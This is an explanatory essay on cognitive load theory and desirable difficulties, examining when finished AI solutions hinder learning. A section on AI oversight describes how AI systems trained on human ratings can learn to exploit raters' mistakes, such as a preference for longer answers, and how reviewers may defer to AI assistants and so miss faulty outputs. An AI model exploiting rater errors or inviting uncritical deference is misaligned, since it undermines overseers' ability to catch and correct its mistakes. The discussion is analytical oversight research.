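# When finished AI solutions impair learning, and whether the same limits apply to people who check AI outputs

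## The question and the two research traditions behind it

AI systems now write complete solutions to problems that people used to solve themselves, from school exercises to computer programs. Two bodies of psychological research are relevant to how reading such solutions affects people. Cognitive load theory is about the limits of human memory and how to teach within them. Research on desirable difficulties is about conditions that make practice harder or slower but improve what people can remember and use later. Both now appear in arguments that AI tutors should hold back answers. A related worry has arisen in AI safety about people who check the work of AI systems with help from AI.

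Consider an exercise from a review of cognitive load theory by three of its main developers, Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas (2019), *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design*. A car accelerates uniformly from rest for one minute and reaches a speed of 2 kilometres per minute. How far has it travelled? Suppose an AI system writes out the solution: with uniform acceleration from rest the average speed is half the final speed, which makes 1 kilometre per minute, so in one minute the car covers 1 kilometre. Two people receive this text. A student has to solve problems of this type in an exam next month, without help. A reviewer has to say whether the solution is right. ("Reviewer" here covers anyone who must judge whether an AI output is correct or safe, including the people whom AI companies call raters.)

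A finished solution can give a student too much help. A student who reads it, agrees with it and moves on has correct homework but may still fail the exam. A tutor could instead have given a hint, or only the question.

A reviewer needs to see the solution to check it, so it can't be withheld, and any help comes in addition to it. For example, a second AI system, the assistant, might report that the solution is correct and add a fluent explanation. This overall judgment is the assistant's verdict, and it is too much help if it leads the reviewer to stop checking. If the first system had multiplied the final speed by the time and arrived at 2 kilometres, a reviewer who trusted a mistaken verdict would have approved the error.

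Success also means something different for students and reviewers. A student who forgets the method has gained nothing, but a reviewer can judge a solution perfectly and forget it within the hour. The reviewer still depends on memory indirectly, because judging the next solution takes knowledge learned earlier and retained.

### Memory, load and learning

Working memory is the store in which a person holds and combines new information for a few seconds. Someone multiplying 17 by 6 in their head keeps 60 and 42 there just long enough to add them. Psychologists have known since the 1950s that it can hold only a little information, and only briefly. Sweller and colleagues stress that these limits apply to new information and effectively disappear for material a person has already organised in long-term memory, a condition most earlier treatments left implicit.

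A schema is a piece of organised knowledge that lets a person handle many details as one unit. A fluent reader of English takes in the word "characteristics" at a glance, while someone still learning the alphabet has to piece it together letter by letter. Similarly, a physics teacher recognises the car exercise as a familiar type of problem and has attention left for the arithmetic.

Researchers classify cognitive load, the demand on working memory, by its source. Intrinsic load comes from the material itself. Chen, Kalyuga and Sweller contrast two school tasks in *The Expertise Reversal Effect is a Variant of the More General Element Interactivity Effect*. A student can learn that Cu stands for copper without thinking about the symbol for hydrogen, so the load at any moment is low even if the list of symbols is long. Solving x − 3 = 2 imposes a higher load because the symbols depend on one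 another (a property called element interactivity), and the student has to consider them all together. Intrinsic load also depends on what the person knows, since someone with a schema for such equations can treat the whole line as a single item. It therefore changes only when the task or the person's knowledge changes.

Extraneous load is the demand added by how material is presented. Sweller (2016), in *Story of a Research Program*, a memoir of the theory's development, describes geometry solutions whose text mentions "Angle ABC" but whose diagram is separate. The reader has to hold the sentence in mind while searching the diagram for the angle. Placing the statement on the diagram removes the search without changing the geometry. A third term, germane load, is also common in this literature. Sweller and colleagues once treated it as a separate quantity, but now use it for the working memory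 a learner devotes to the task's intrinsic demands, so it doesn't add to the total load.

A worked example is a problem shown with its full, correct, step-by-step solution for study. For the problem "a + b = c, solve for a", it would show the subtraction of b from both sides and then the result, a = c − b, rather than the result alone. The AI-written solution to the car exercise can serve as a worked example for the student if it is correct. The reviewer cannot treat it as one, because a worked example is correct by definition and the reviewer still has to establish whether this solution is. This is one reason to be careful about applying classroom advice to checking AI work.

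The distinction between learning and performance matters just as much. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) defines learning as "relatively permanent changes in behavior or knowledge" that support long-term retention and transfer, which is the use of knowledge in situations unlike those of the lesson. Performance is what an observer can measure during practice or immediately after it. The paper gives the example of a newcomer to a city who gradually learns the route to work by riding the bus, though nobody can tell until the newcomer has to drive. Performance can also occur without learning, as when a student solves ten exercises with a model solution open on the desk but cannot start the eleventh once it is gone.

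### Where the two traditions came from

John Sweller, an educational psychologist at the University of New South Wales, traces cognitive load theory to a puzzle experiment he published with Bob Mawer and Wally Howe in 1982. Undergraduates had to turn one number into another using only two moves, multiplying by 3 and subtracting 29. To turn 15 into 16, for example, they had to multiply by 3 to get 45, then subtract 29. Longer puzzles required repeating the same two moves several times. The students solved the puzzles without much trouble, but Sweller recalls that very few of them noticed that the solution was always to alternate the moves. It seemed obvious to him that he could have taught them the rule just by stating it.

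Sweller then spent several years working out why. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who studied human problem solving in Pittsburgh, had described how people usually compare where they are with where they want to be and look for a move that narrows the gap. Sweller reasoned that this comparison takes up so much working memory that little remains for noticing what the successful moves have in common, so a person can solve a problem without learning anything from it. In 1985 he and Graham Cooper reported research on the alternative, worked examples in algebra, and his *Cognitive Load During Problem Solving* (1988) was the first full statement of the theory. Its central claim was that conventional problem solving is a poor way to acquire schemas because it uses up the working memory needed to acquire them. Sweller, who is not a neutral source, says other researchers were hostile to the work on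 worked examples or ignored it for about two decades. Most of the field was enthusiastic about teaching through problem solving at the time.

Robert Bjork, a memory researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, came to the subject partly through the training of adults. He co-edited reports for a committee of the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, on ways to improve human performance. One of these reports, *In the Mind's Eye* (1991), warned that "learning and performance are not the same". The phrase "desirable difficulties" dates from 1994, when Bjork's *Memory and Metamemory Considerations in the Training of Human Beings* argued that methods that speed up progress during training can fail to support later performance, while others that seem to make training harder can improve it.

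The committee returned to this theme in the epilogue to the National Research Council's *Learning, Remembering, Believing* (1994), which drew on more than two dozen visits to military, commercial, governmental and educational sites. It thought that most trainers arrange training so that trainees make few mistakes. Trainers have a motive for this, since their own superiors may judge them by trainees' scores during the course or by satisfaction forms at the end. One result, in the committee's view, is a habit of "providing solutions and answers" that trainees could have produced themselves, although people tend to remember what they produce better than what they only read (the generation effect). The committee called such aids crutches and added that they also mislead trainees, who perform well under easy conditions and become confident of a skill they do not have.

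The two traditions seem to give opposite advice about finished solutions. Sweller's work with puzzles led him to wonder whether "we should be showing students how to solve problems" instead of leaving them to find solutions themselves. Bjork and Bjork (2023), in *Introducing Desirable Difficulties Into Practice and Instruction*, urge teachers to create conditions in which students generate the knowledge or skill, rather than presenting it again. An AI tutor cannot follow both recommendations with the same student on the same exercise.

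Both sides, however, limit their advice. Sweller and colleagues accept that worked examples are less effective for people with high expertise. Bjork and Bjork warn that a difficulty becomes undesirable when the learner lacks the background to respond to it successfully. They also say they have sometimes regretted the term "desirable difficulties", because teachers may take it to mean that any difficulty will do. The two groups may therefore disagree partly because they have different students in mind.

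### People who check AI outputs

Both traditions developed to study people who are trying to learn. Reviewers of AI outputs have a different task, and their judgments affect much more than the item they are reviewing. Many developers of language models use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate or compare outputs. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences, and train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If raters make the same mistake often enough, the language model learns to produce outputs that the mistake favors.

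*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI, discusses answer length as a possible case. Raters who are tired or cannot properly assess the content may assume that longer is better, and training can then exploit that preference. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), also from Google DeepMind, notes that ratings are used to evaluate and monitor models as well as to train them. A bad rating can therefore also hide a fault from the people who would have fixed it. Where a program can check the answer, developers can use that check as the training signal, but no such program exists for much of what people want from AI systems, such as a sound summary or sensible advice.

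Reviewing gets harder as AI systems take on work that their reviewers could not do. Amplified oversight uses AI to help people supervise AI systems whose work they could not judge well alone. Shah and colleagues say the feedback should be as good as that of a person who understood all of the AI system's reasons for producing the output and could reflect on the decision without limit. Their example is a legal contract of several thousand pages, which expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify. A second AI system that specialises in finding flaws could point to a few lines, and a person could quickly judge whether those lines contain a flaw. The method relies on flaws being easier to recognise than to find. Many researchers call the field scalable oversight, but Jain and colleagues explain that this older name can also suggest overseeing a large number of outputs, which is a separate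 problem.

This kind of assistance risks deference, which means accepting an AI judgment without an independent check, whether or not that is reasonable. A fact-checker defers when the assistant labels a sentence accurate and they record "accurate" without opening a source. Shah and colleagues raise the possibility that a rater whom the assistant has "spoon-fed" the answer, with a persuasive explanation, "might always defer to the AI assistant", which could cancel the benefit of having a person involved. They present this as a risk that designers should guard against and do not claim to have observed it. Researchers have run experiments with raters on how the form of the help affects reliance.

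A reviewer who always defers to an AI assistant is exactly as accurate as the assistant. If the assistant is wrong on one item in ten, the reviewer is wrong on the same items, and the human rating adds no information to the AI rating. If the assistant is right more often than the person it helps, a reviewer who follows it will still record more correct ratings than one who works alone. But that reviewer will catch none of the assistant's mistakes, and oversight exists largely for the cases in which the AI system is wrong.

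Teachers also use the word "spoon-feeding", but for a different harm. The spoon-fed student hands in good work, then struggles when the help is gone. A reviewer's wrong rating can do damage immediately, by going into training or letting a faulty output through, and the reviewer may also lose skill later. Advice about how much to show students may or may not suit reviewers, so two questions need separate answers. The first is when a finished solution helps a person learn and when it gets in the way. The second is which of the mechanisms responsible also apply to reviewers, who have to judge correctly now and still be able to do so later.

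## Why studying a finished solution helps a beginner

Cognitive load theory holds that a finished solution helps beginners because it spares them from having to search for one. For example, a student might have to solve (a + b)/c = d for a. According to *Cognitive Load During Problem Solving*, someone with a schema for such equations recognises the type and knows which move it normally requires, here multiplying both sides by c. Beginners have no such schema, so they have to search for the right move.

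Beginners usually solve such problems by means-ends analysis, a method Newell and Simon described. For example, a student solving (a + b)/c = d for a sees that b and c must be removed from the left side. The student first subtracts b, but this gives (a + b)/c − b = d − b, which is no closer to the goal. The student goes back and multiplies by c instead, which gives a + b = cd, then compares this with the goal again and subtracts b to get the correct answer, a = cd − b.

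During this search, the student has to keep track of the equation, the goal, the difference between them, the available moves and the failed attempt. According to an article in School News (2020), a New Zealand education magazine, working memory can hold only two to three new items, for about 20 seconds. The useful lesson is to connect a feature of the problem with a move, in this case to undo the division first when the whole sum is divided by something. To notice this connection, the student would have to look back from the move that worked to the equation that made it the right move. Paas and Van Merriënboer (1994) argue that search prevents novices from attending to these earlier states of the problem and the moves that go with them. The student may therefore get the right answer and still have to search again the next day when given (p + q)/r = s.

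If pursuing a goal fills working memory, removing the goal should help students learn, even when nobody shows them a solution. Instead of asking students to find Angle X in a geometry diagram, a teacher can ask them to find the value of as many angles as possible. Students then have no specific goal to work backwards from or to keep comparing their progress against. In an early test of this idea, Sweller and Marvin Levine found that puzzles without a specific goal led to substantially better transfer. Sweller's later work with three schoolteachers extended the result to geometry and physics. These students still did all the work themselves, so the result is good evidence that searching for a way to reach the goal impairs learning, and not simply the lack of an explanation.

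A worked example shows the student each step, so they don't have to search for it. For the equation above, the second line would be a + b = cd and the third would be a = cd − b. The student can then use the spare mental capacity to consider why the multiplication came first.

### Counting the elements in a problem

Element interactivity is a rough measure of these demands. In *Relations Between the Worked Example and Generation Effects on Immediate and Delayed Tests*, Chen, Kalyuga and Sweller (2016) counted the elements that a beginner must process together in two tasks. The simpler task, solving ax = b for x, has six: a, the implied multiplication sign, x, the equals sign, b, and the symbol to solve for. Each of the six also relates to at least one other, which brings the total to at least 12 for a beginner, though it may be one for an expert.

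Their larger count is for a trigonometry exercise in which students simplify √2 sin(α + π/4) to sin α + cos α. The students were about 16 and had not yet studied the topic.

| What the student has to handle | Elements |
|---|---|
| The original expression | 11 |
| The formula to recall, sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B | 16 |
| The expression after applying the formula | 19 |
| The values of the sine and cosine of π/4 | 8 |
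| Opening the brackets to reach the last line | 17 |
| Total | 71 |

The two totals count different things. The 12 includes relations between symbols, while the 71 is the sum of the symbols in successive lines, without the relations. A student also does not have to hold all 71 in mind at once, because the earlier lines stay on the paper. Chen, Kalyuga and Sweller add the lines together because a mistake or omission in one blocks the rest, and they call the result an estimate. A rough figure is enough for their purpose because both totals are far above two or three.

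The same unit also measures extraneous load. An unguided problem doesn't show which elements matter, so the student also has to keep possible moves and abandoned attempts in mind. A worked example removes those extra elements without changing the algebra.

### The evidence from experiments

Sweller and Cooper (1985) reported five experiments in *The Use of Worked Examples as a Substitute for Problem Solving in Learning Algebra*. The first compared Year 9 pupils, Year 11 pupils and university mathematics students. The more experienced students were better at recalling equations and at telling apart equations that looked alike but needed different methods, which fits the idea that experience builds schemas. The other four tested worked examples against conventional problems. Students studied the examples in much less time than others took to solve the problems, and afterwards they solved similar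 problems faster and with fewer mistakes. In the fifth experiment, which controlled for study time, the students who had studied examples took about half as long on similar test problems and made a fifth as many errors, according to Matuschak's notes on the paper.

However, the benefit appeared only on problems with the same structure as those the students had studied. A student who had studied (a + b)/c = d might do well on (p + q)/r = s but still get stuck on a/c + b = d, where the subtraction comes first. Sweller and Cooper concluded that beginners have only a limited number of schemas and may need considerable practice on a wider range of problems before they can extract general rules.

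Later researchers found that better-chosen examples can help students solve a wider range of problems. *Learning from Examples* (Atkinson, Derry and colleagues, 2000) reviews an experiment by Reed and Bolstad on word problems about people working at different rates. College students who saw one simple and one complex example did better on the test than students who saw a single example, even when the single example came with written procedures. They could also solve several problems whose structure differed from both examples. In another experiment, Paas and Van Merriënboer gave technical-school students six geometry problems, either to solve or to study with solutions. Those who studied solutions did better on a test that required combining what they had learned in new ways, and they also gained more from a varied set of problems. The narrow benefit found in 1985 may therefore be partly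 due to the narrow range of examples.

Atkinson and colleagues also explain why studying examples helps mainly beginners. They draw on a theory in which people first solve problems by analogy with an example they know, then form rules they can put into words, and become fast and automatic only after long practice. Examples matter most at the start. Speed comes from solving problems, and people who already know the material can even learn less from studying examples than from solving problems.

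*A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues, 2023) provides the broadest estimate for mathematics, based on 181 effect sizes from 55 studies in 43 articles. On average, students who studied worked examples scored almost half a standard deviation higher than comparison students (g = 0.48). The University of Delaware, where three of the four researchers worked, translates this into 18 percentile points, enough to move a student from the middle of the comparison group to above about two thirds of it. Adler's *Worked Examples* describes a typical experiment, in which some students alternate between studying examples and solving problems, while others only solve problems. The result therefore applies to examples combined with practice, mostly in middle-school algebra and geometry.

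The effects vary very widely around the average. In an earlier version of the analysis, with 49 studies, Clerjuste, Chawla and colleagues (2022) found effects from −1.80 to 4.66, and 41 of the 185 were negative. Chance accounted for only about 6% of the variation, and none of the features they tested, such as school level or the type of example, explained the rest. According to Adler, the final analysis found mixed results for prior knowledge. Some studies showed a larger benefit for students who knew more, some for students who knew less, and others showed no difference. A teacher can reasonably expect worked examples to help on average, but the average doesn't reliably predict their effect in a particular lesson.

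Barbieri and colleagues found, surprisingly, that worked examples helped less when accompanied by self-explanation prompts, which are questions asking students to explain a step. Atkinson and colleagues reproduce a worked example about drawing two balls, without replacement, from a box of three red and two white balls. The solution multiplies the probability of drawing red first (3/5) by the probability of then drawing white (2/4) to get 3/10. Adler's sample prompt would suit this example: "Why did they multiply the two probabilities?"

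One reason Barbieri and colleagues propose, as reported in Learning and the Brain's *Using "Worked Examples" in Mathematics Instruction*, is that students often explain badly. A student who knows little may give a weak explanation or base it on a misconception. They mention a study in which students who knew little about earthquakes wrote poor explanations of their causes and learned less. Prompts to explain also take time and working memory that a beginner could have used to study the example.

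The finding undermines the assumption that adding "explain this step" to a solution will reliably help students learn more from it. It does not settle whether prompts do harm, because it comes from comparing different studies, and those with prompts may have differed from the others in other ways. Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023) reports figures from a separate meta-analysis by Bisra and colleagues, in which the average effect of prompts was 0.36 for students studying worked examples and 0.79 for students reading text. Students without prompts may also explain the steps to themselves silently.

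Critics have also argued that worked examples might lose their advantage if they were compared with well-supported practice instead of problems solved without help. Schwonke and colleagues, in *The worked-example effect*, tested this with a Cognitive Tutor, a computer program that supports students as they solve problems. They compared the standard program with a version in which worked examples gradually gave way to problems. In the first experiment, students given the examples reached comparable skill and understanding in less time. In the second, they again took less time and also gained a deeper conceptual understanding. Examples were therefore still useful when compared with a good tutor, though only the time saving appeared in both experiments.

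### How an AI answer differs from a worked example

An AI system can write out the same three steps for the box-of-balls problem, and a student could study them as a worked example. Whether they have the same effect depends on conditions that the experiments provided but ordinary AI use may not.

A teacher or researcher has checked that a worked example is correct. Suppose an AI system multiplied 3/5 by 2/5, without accounting for the first ball staying out of the box. A beginner would find this solution just as easy to follow and would learn a method that fails. *Ascertaining Learning* (Osano, 2026), a paper on university mathematics, describes generative AI as "fluently, confidently wrong in ways a novice cannot detect". The step-by-step explanation that helps a beginner when it is correct also makes a mistake more persuasive. Osano's source for these errors dates from 2023, and AI systems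 have since become far more reliable, particularly on school exercises like this one, but a beginner still cannot tell which answers are wrong.

In experiments, worked examples are usually followed by practice problems. Chen, Kalyuga and Sweller gave students two worked examples, each followed by a similar problem to solve, and Atkinson and colleagues recommend placing examples close to matching practice problems. The practice problem makes the student use the method while it is fresh and shows whether they have understood it. When a student asks an AI system for the answer to a homework question, that question no longer serves as practice. The student can ask for another problem, but has to choose to do so.

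The students in these experiments also had a reason to study, because the researchers set aside time for reading the examples and then gave a test. A student with homework due in ten minutes may only want to finish it, and can copy the three steps without asking why the second fraction has a 4 at the bottom. That student still doesn't have to search for a solution, but doesn't use the freed working memory to understand the steps.

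Osano's main argument is similar. Universities have long treated correct written work as evidence of understanding, because marking a procedure is easier than finding out what a student understands. AI systems can now produce the work, so a correct solution is weaker evidence that the student has learned. Osano adds that worked examples have always helped because students explain the steps and then solve problems alone, not because the examples are rich. A more complete and fluent answer may leave students less of that work to do. Some evidence suggests that explanations can have this effect even in solved problems written for teaching. LearnLab's reference page *Worked examples* lists a 2002 paper by Schworm and Renkl titled "Learning by solved example problems: Instructional explanations reduce self-explanation activity".

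Osano also gives the counterargument that calling an AI answer a worked example without the student's effort "undersells the tool", because an AI system can explain each step, connect it to the theory and answer questions. A student who cannot see why the second fraction is 2/4 can ask the system, which a textbook does not allow. A designer could instead have the system hold back the answer, ask the student for an attempt and correct that attempt. In Osano's view, the outcome depends on the design, not on the technology itself.

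The evidence on prompts complicates both sides of this argument. If beginners often explain badly, a system that demands explanations may not teach them more than one that gives a clear solution. But the proposed reason for the disappointing results is that students' explanations went wrong, and an AI system, unlike a printed prompt, could correct them immediately. Osano's paper is an argument and does not test either possibility.

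### Criticisms of cognitive load theory

The claim that worked examples help beginners rests on test scores. The working-memory explanation is harder to establish, partly because nobody can observe cognitive load directly. Researchers often measure it with a rating scale devised by Paas and van Merriënboer, on which students report how much mental effort a task took. A low rating may mean that the solution was clear or that the student skimmed it, and a high one may reflect a confusing layout or hard thought about the principle. The scale can't distinguish between the two causes of a given rating, although in the theory they have opposite effects on learning.

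Defenders can reply that the main evidence does not depend on ratings, since the experiments compare what students can do afterwards. They can also cite element interactivity, which researchers can count before an experiment begins. This count helps their case, but it depends on what each student already knows. Chen, Kalyuga and Sweller gave a count of 71 for students new to the topic. For students a year ahead, who had already studied it, they said only that the count would be much lower.

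Germane load caused a different problem. The theory used to treat it as a separate quantity, the useful effort of building schemas, which let researchers explain almost any result. If a demanding lesson worked, they could say the extra load was germane, and if it failed, they could say the load was extraneous. The revised definition takes germane load out of the total, but not everyone has adopted it. Osano still uses the older sense, and describes the advice to learn a method before handing it to an AI system as a way to preserve germane load.

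The revision makes the theory easier to test, but the theory still explains little about whether students will use the working memory that a worked example frees. Chen, Kalyuga and Sweller cite a proposal by Kalyuga and Singh that would put motivating and engaging students outside the theory's scope. Leaving motivation out may matter little for volunteers in an experiment, but motivation may determine whether a student who only wants to finish the homework learns anything from the solution.

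Critics also object that the theory's supporters explain failures after they happen. After worked examples succeeded in algebra, Sweller's group tried them in geometry and physics and found no benefit. He recalls that they were "mystified". Several years later they concluded that students had been using up working memory by moving between the text and the diagram. In many other experiments, students learned more from a diagram with speech than from a diagram with written text, but some experiments showed the reverse. Sweller's group then attributed the reversals to long, complex speech that students could not go back over. If examples help only when they reduce unnecessary load, and a failure counts as proof that they did not reduce it, no result could count against the theory.

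Sweller replies that every teaching method has limits, and that finding them is as important as finding the method. The stronger defence is that his group later tested the geometry explanation. According to Atkinson and colleagues, Tarmizi and Sweller first found that students given conventional geometry examples did no better than students who solved problems, and took longer on the test. The researchers then moved the written explanations into the diagram and left the geometry unchanged. If the layout had caused the failure, this change should have restored the benefit, and it did in two further experiments. Ward and Sweller found the same pattern with physics homework in high schools.

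## Why easier practice can lead to worse retention

Experiments on worked examples show that students can learn from a solution they did not produce. But according to memory research, a student can follow a solution easily today and be unable to reproduce it next week. Bjork and Bjork explain this with a theory they first published in 1992, in which every item in memory has two separate strengths.

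### Storage strength and retrieval strength

Storage strength is how well a person has learned an item and connected it with related knowledge. Retrieval strength is how easily the person can recall it at the moment, given the cues around them. Both are high for the address of a house where someone has lived for years. The address of a shop they visited for the first time this morning may have high retrieval strength all day but minimal storage strength. The name of a best friend from elementary school has high storage strength even if the person can't recall it now, and it may come back in a different setting. Both are low for a point in a lecture that the person did not understand and cannot recall that evening.

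Bjork and Bjork assume that storage strength, once gained, never declines, while retrieval strength falls as time passes and cues change. A student's current performance depends on retrieval strength, so a test immediately after studying is a poor measure of storage strength.

They also assume that the easier an item is to recall, the less storage strength a person gains from seeing or recalling it again. Suppose a student reads in the solution to the car exercise that the average speed is half the final speed. Rereading the line a minute later adds little because the student still has it in mind, but rereading it on Thursday, after half forgetting it, adds more. *A Special Issue Introduction*, a 2026 overview of educational uses of cognitive psychology, suggests this is because people probably think more deeply about something when they notice that their memory of it has faded.

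This explains why it helps to space study sessions apart. The student remembers less at the start of the second session but gains more storage strength from it.

Interleaving means mixing several types of problem instead of practising one type at a time. This spaces out the practice on each type and changes the cues available to the student. In a set of twenty exercises on Pythagoras's theorem, the student knows which method to use before reading the question, and the previous exercise is a reminder of how to apply it. These cues make the method easy to recall, but an exam won't provide them. Although spacing and interleaving can improve retention of science lessons, they sometimes make it harder for students to work out the general principles, according to *The Science of Learning and the Learning of Science*, an Association for Psychological Science report on a project in college laboratories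 and middle-school classrooms.

Retrieval practice means recalling something from memory instead of reading it again. Bjork and Bjork assume that recalling an item raises both its storage strength and its retrieval strength more than restudying it does. Their theory doesn't derive this benefit from anything more basic. The same assumption covers generation, which means producing an answer instead of reading it, as long as the person produces it from what they already know.

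Kornell (2025), in *Does Memory Accessibility Affect How Much We Learn from Studying?*, tested whether difficulty of recall itself makes restudying more effective. In the second of two experiments, 145 people studied 48 words and later tried to recall each one from its first two letters, after which they saw the correct answer. Just before each attempt they read a sentence, which for half the words was a hint, such as "The sea wave was huge" for "ocean". They recalled 61% of the hinted words and 31% of the others. On the final test, however, they scored almost the same on both, with 50% for the hinted words and 49% for the others. If difficult recall increased learning, they should have scored higher on the words without hints.

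Kornell suggests that the benefit of spacing may come from forgetting rather than momentary difficulty, since people had forgotten both sets of words equally before they restudied them. This is compatible with Bjork and Bjork's theory, which Kornell reads as attributing the benefit to changes in study conditions over time. The final test came straight after practice, so a difference could still have emerged later. But the experiment gives reason not to assume that anything that makes recall harder will improve learning.

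### Experiments on generation and recall

In *The Generation Effect*, Slamecka and Graf (1978) established that people remember words they produce better than words they read. In their first experiment, 24 students at the University of Toronto went through 100 cards. Some saw complete pairs such as "rapid-fast". Others saw "rapid-f", knew that the second word had to be a synonym, and produced "fast" themselves. The task was designed so that both groups ended up with the same words, and all the students said both words aloud. Those who produced the second words were better at picking them out from a list afterwards, and more confident in their choices.

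The fifth experiment measured recall. Another 24 students worked through 66 rhyming pairs, producing the second word in half of them and reading it in the other half. Over five rounds, they recalled 68% of the words they had produced and 61% of those they had read.

The gain of seven percentage points is modest and may be an overestimate. Hirshman and Bjork (1988) found that the effect appears larger when the same people both read and generate, partly because they may pay more attention to the items they have to produce. But the effect is real, since the first experiment found it with separate groups. All the tests took place within minutes of practice, so these experiments do not show how long the advantage lasts.

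The students also already knew all the words. They only had to remember which ones had come up, whereas a student of physics has to learn something new. Later researchers extended the effect to less familiar material. In *A Generation Advantage for Multiplication Skill and Nonword Vocabulary Acquisition*, for example, generation helped people learn made-up words paired with English nouns. Bjork, deWinstanley and Storm (2007) add trivia questions and mathematical problems, but note that the advantage can shrink or disappear under some conditions.

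In *Test-Enhanced Learning*, Roediger and Karpicke (2006) compared rereading with practising recall over delays of up to a week. In their first experiment, 120 students each read two short passages. They then spent seven minutes rereading one passage and seven minutes writing down all they could remember of the other, without feedback. Students tested five minutes later recalled 81% of the passage they had reread and 75% of the one they had practised recalling. Those tested after two days recalled 54% and 68%, and those tested after a week recalled 42% and 56%.

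In the second experiment, 180 students each learned one passage over four periods, using one of three methods. They then rated from 1 to 7 how well they expected to remember it a week later.

| Learning periods | Average times read | Expected memory (1–7) | Recall after 5 minutes | Recall after 1 week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four of study | 14.2 | 4.8 | 83% | 40% |
| Three of study, one of recall | 10.3 | 4.2 | 78% | 56% |
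| One of study, three of recall | 3.4 | 4.0 | 71% | 61% |

The ranking after a week was the reverse of the ranking after five minutes. Students who only studied had read the passage about four times as often as those who practised recall three times, yet they remembered a third less a week later. They had also been the most confident. The gap between the two recall groups (61% and 56%) could be due to chance, but both clearly outscored the group that only studied.

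Recall periods in this second experiment lasted ten minutes and study periods five, so students who practised recall also spent longer on the passage. Extra time cannot explain the 14-point advantage on the delayed test in the first experiment, where the two activities took equally long.

It is harder to rule out that the recall groups did better because their practice matched the final test, which asked students to write down what they remembered. Roediger and Karpicke say that people do better when they have practised the skill a later test requires. Their results therefore can't separate a general gain in storage strength from a good match between practice and test. For a student who will have to solve problems without help, both explanations favour practising without help.

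Recalling facts about sea otters is also simpler than solving a physics problem, and researchers dispute how far such results extend to complex material. The Association for Psychological Science describes one test with a more demanding lesson, about which planets could support life. Some questions required students to combine information about a planet's mass and its distance from its sun, while others covered each topic separately. Students who had to combine the two did worse during the lesson but better on new questions 48 hours later. Students also retained more in the long term when they gave free responses than when they filled in blanks.

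### Why learners misjudge what they have learned

According to *Metacognitive Management of Attention in Online Learning* (2024), people cannot feel whether they are building storage strength. They do notice difficulty, and they may take it as a sign that they are learning badly. They can make the opposite mistake when something is easy. For example, when people read a text twice in a row, the second reading feels fluent, and they can confuse this fluency with understanding (Bjork and Yan, 2014).

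*Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 149 students in introductory physics courses at Harvard. Each student attended one lecture and one active class, on different topics. In the lecture, the instructor solved sample problems while students filled in the answers on a handout. In the active class, students first tried each problem in small groups, with some help from the instructor, and then received the same full solution as in the lecture version. At the end of each class, students rated how much they felt they had learned and then took a 12-question multiple-choice test.

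Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher after the active class but rated their own learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. Both classes received the finished solution, so the difference came from what students did before they saw it. The active class combined group discussion, the instructor's help and other elements, and the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Students took the test immediately after class, so it did not measure retention.

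Deslauriers and colleagues attribute the misjudgment largely to fluency. In interviews, 15 of 17 students described the active class as disjointed compared with the lecture. Students who rated the instructor as effective also felt they had learned more, and once the researchers controlled for this rating, the type of class made no difference to how much students felt they had learned. This suggests that fluency influenced their judgment, but students may also rate an instructor as effective because they feel they have learned. Deslauriers and colleagues also cite a more direct test, in which students watched a five-minute video of either a fluent lecturer or one who spoke unclearly and avoided eye contact. Those who saw the poor speaker expected to remember less, but both groups recalled the same amount.

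People can misjudge which way of practising works better even after trying both. Bjork and Bjork describe a study with Veronica Yan in which people learned categories better through interleaving, but still believed that practising one category at a time had worked better for them. Even after the researchers told them that 90% of people learn better with interleaving, most kept this belief, apparently because they thought they were in the other 10%.

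But students do not always feel that they learn less from active classes. Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues (2024), in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, ran a similar experiment with 146 second-year medical students. After the active session, the students' test scores were 0.27 standard deviations higher and their feeling of learning was 0.56 standard deviations higher. Boedeker and colleagues suggest that more advanced students may be better judges of their own learning. Deslauriers and colleagues found some support for this at Harvard, where the feeling of learning matched test scores more closely among students who knew more physics. The medical students had also taken team-based classes in their first year, so the active format may have felt less strange to them.

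### What makes a difficulty desirable

A difficulty is desirable only if the learner can overcome it. Robert Bjork (2013), in *Desirable Difficulties Perspective on Learning*, applies this to generation, where learners need enough prior knowledge and enough cues to produce the answer. For example, students asked to write down the formula for sin(A + B) when they have never seen it have nothing to retrieve, so they can only guess or give up.

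An attempt can be useful even if it doesn't produce the right answer. Bjork and Bjork say it may be enough for the learner to bring some relevant knowledge to mind before studying the answer. Kornell cites experiments in which people learned more from a correct answer after first trying and failing to recall it. The Harvard students also began with problems they did not know how to solve, then received help and a full solution. This makes the condition less strict but harder to apply, because a teacher has to judge whether a failed attempt will prepare the student for the answer or just waste time.

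The difficulty must also make learners use the mental processes they will need later. Multitasking, which Kornell mentions as a difficulty that impairs learning, does not do this. A student who answers messages while reading the solution to the car exercise may manage both, but the extra effort goes into switching attention, and the exam will require working out an average speed. In the milder case of the unclear lecture, students coped, but making out what the lecturer was saying did not help them remember the content.

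### What this predicts for finished solutions

A student who solves the car exercise alone has to recall how average speed relates to final speed, then produce the remaining steps. A finished solution removes the need for this retrieval and generation because every line is in view. Rereading a line right away adds little storage strength. A clear, fluent solution also gives the student a stronger feeling of understanding.

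To test this, a researcher could divide students who know enough to solve a set of problems into two groups. One group would read finished solutions and the other would produce their own, with equal time for both. Research on desirable difficulties predicts three results:

1. During practice, with the solutions available, the readers perform at least as well as the other group.
2. On a test several days later, without any help, the readers do worse.
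3. The readers are more overconfident, meaning that their forecasts of the later score exceed their actual score by a wider margin.

Roediger and Karpicke's second experiment fits this pattern. Its students gave ratings instead of predicting a score, so the results show that those who only studied were too confident relative to the others, but not by how many points.

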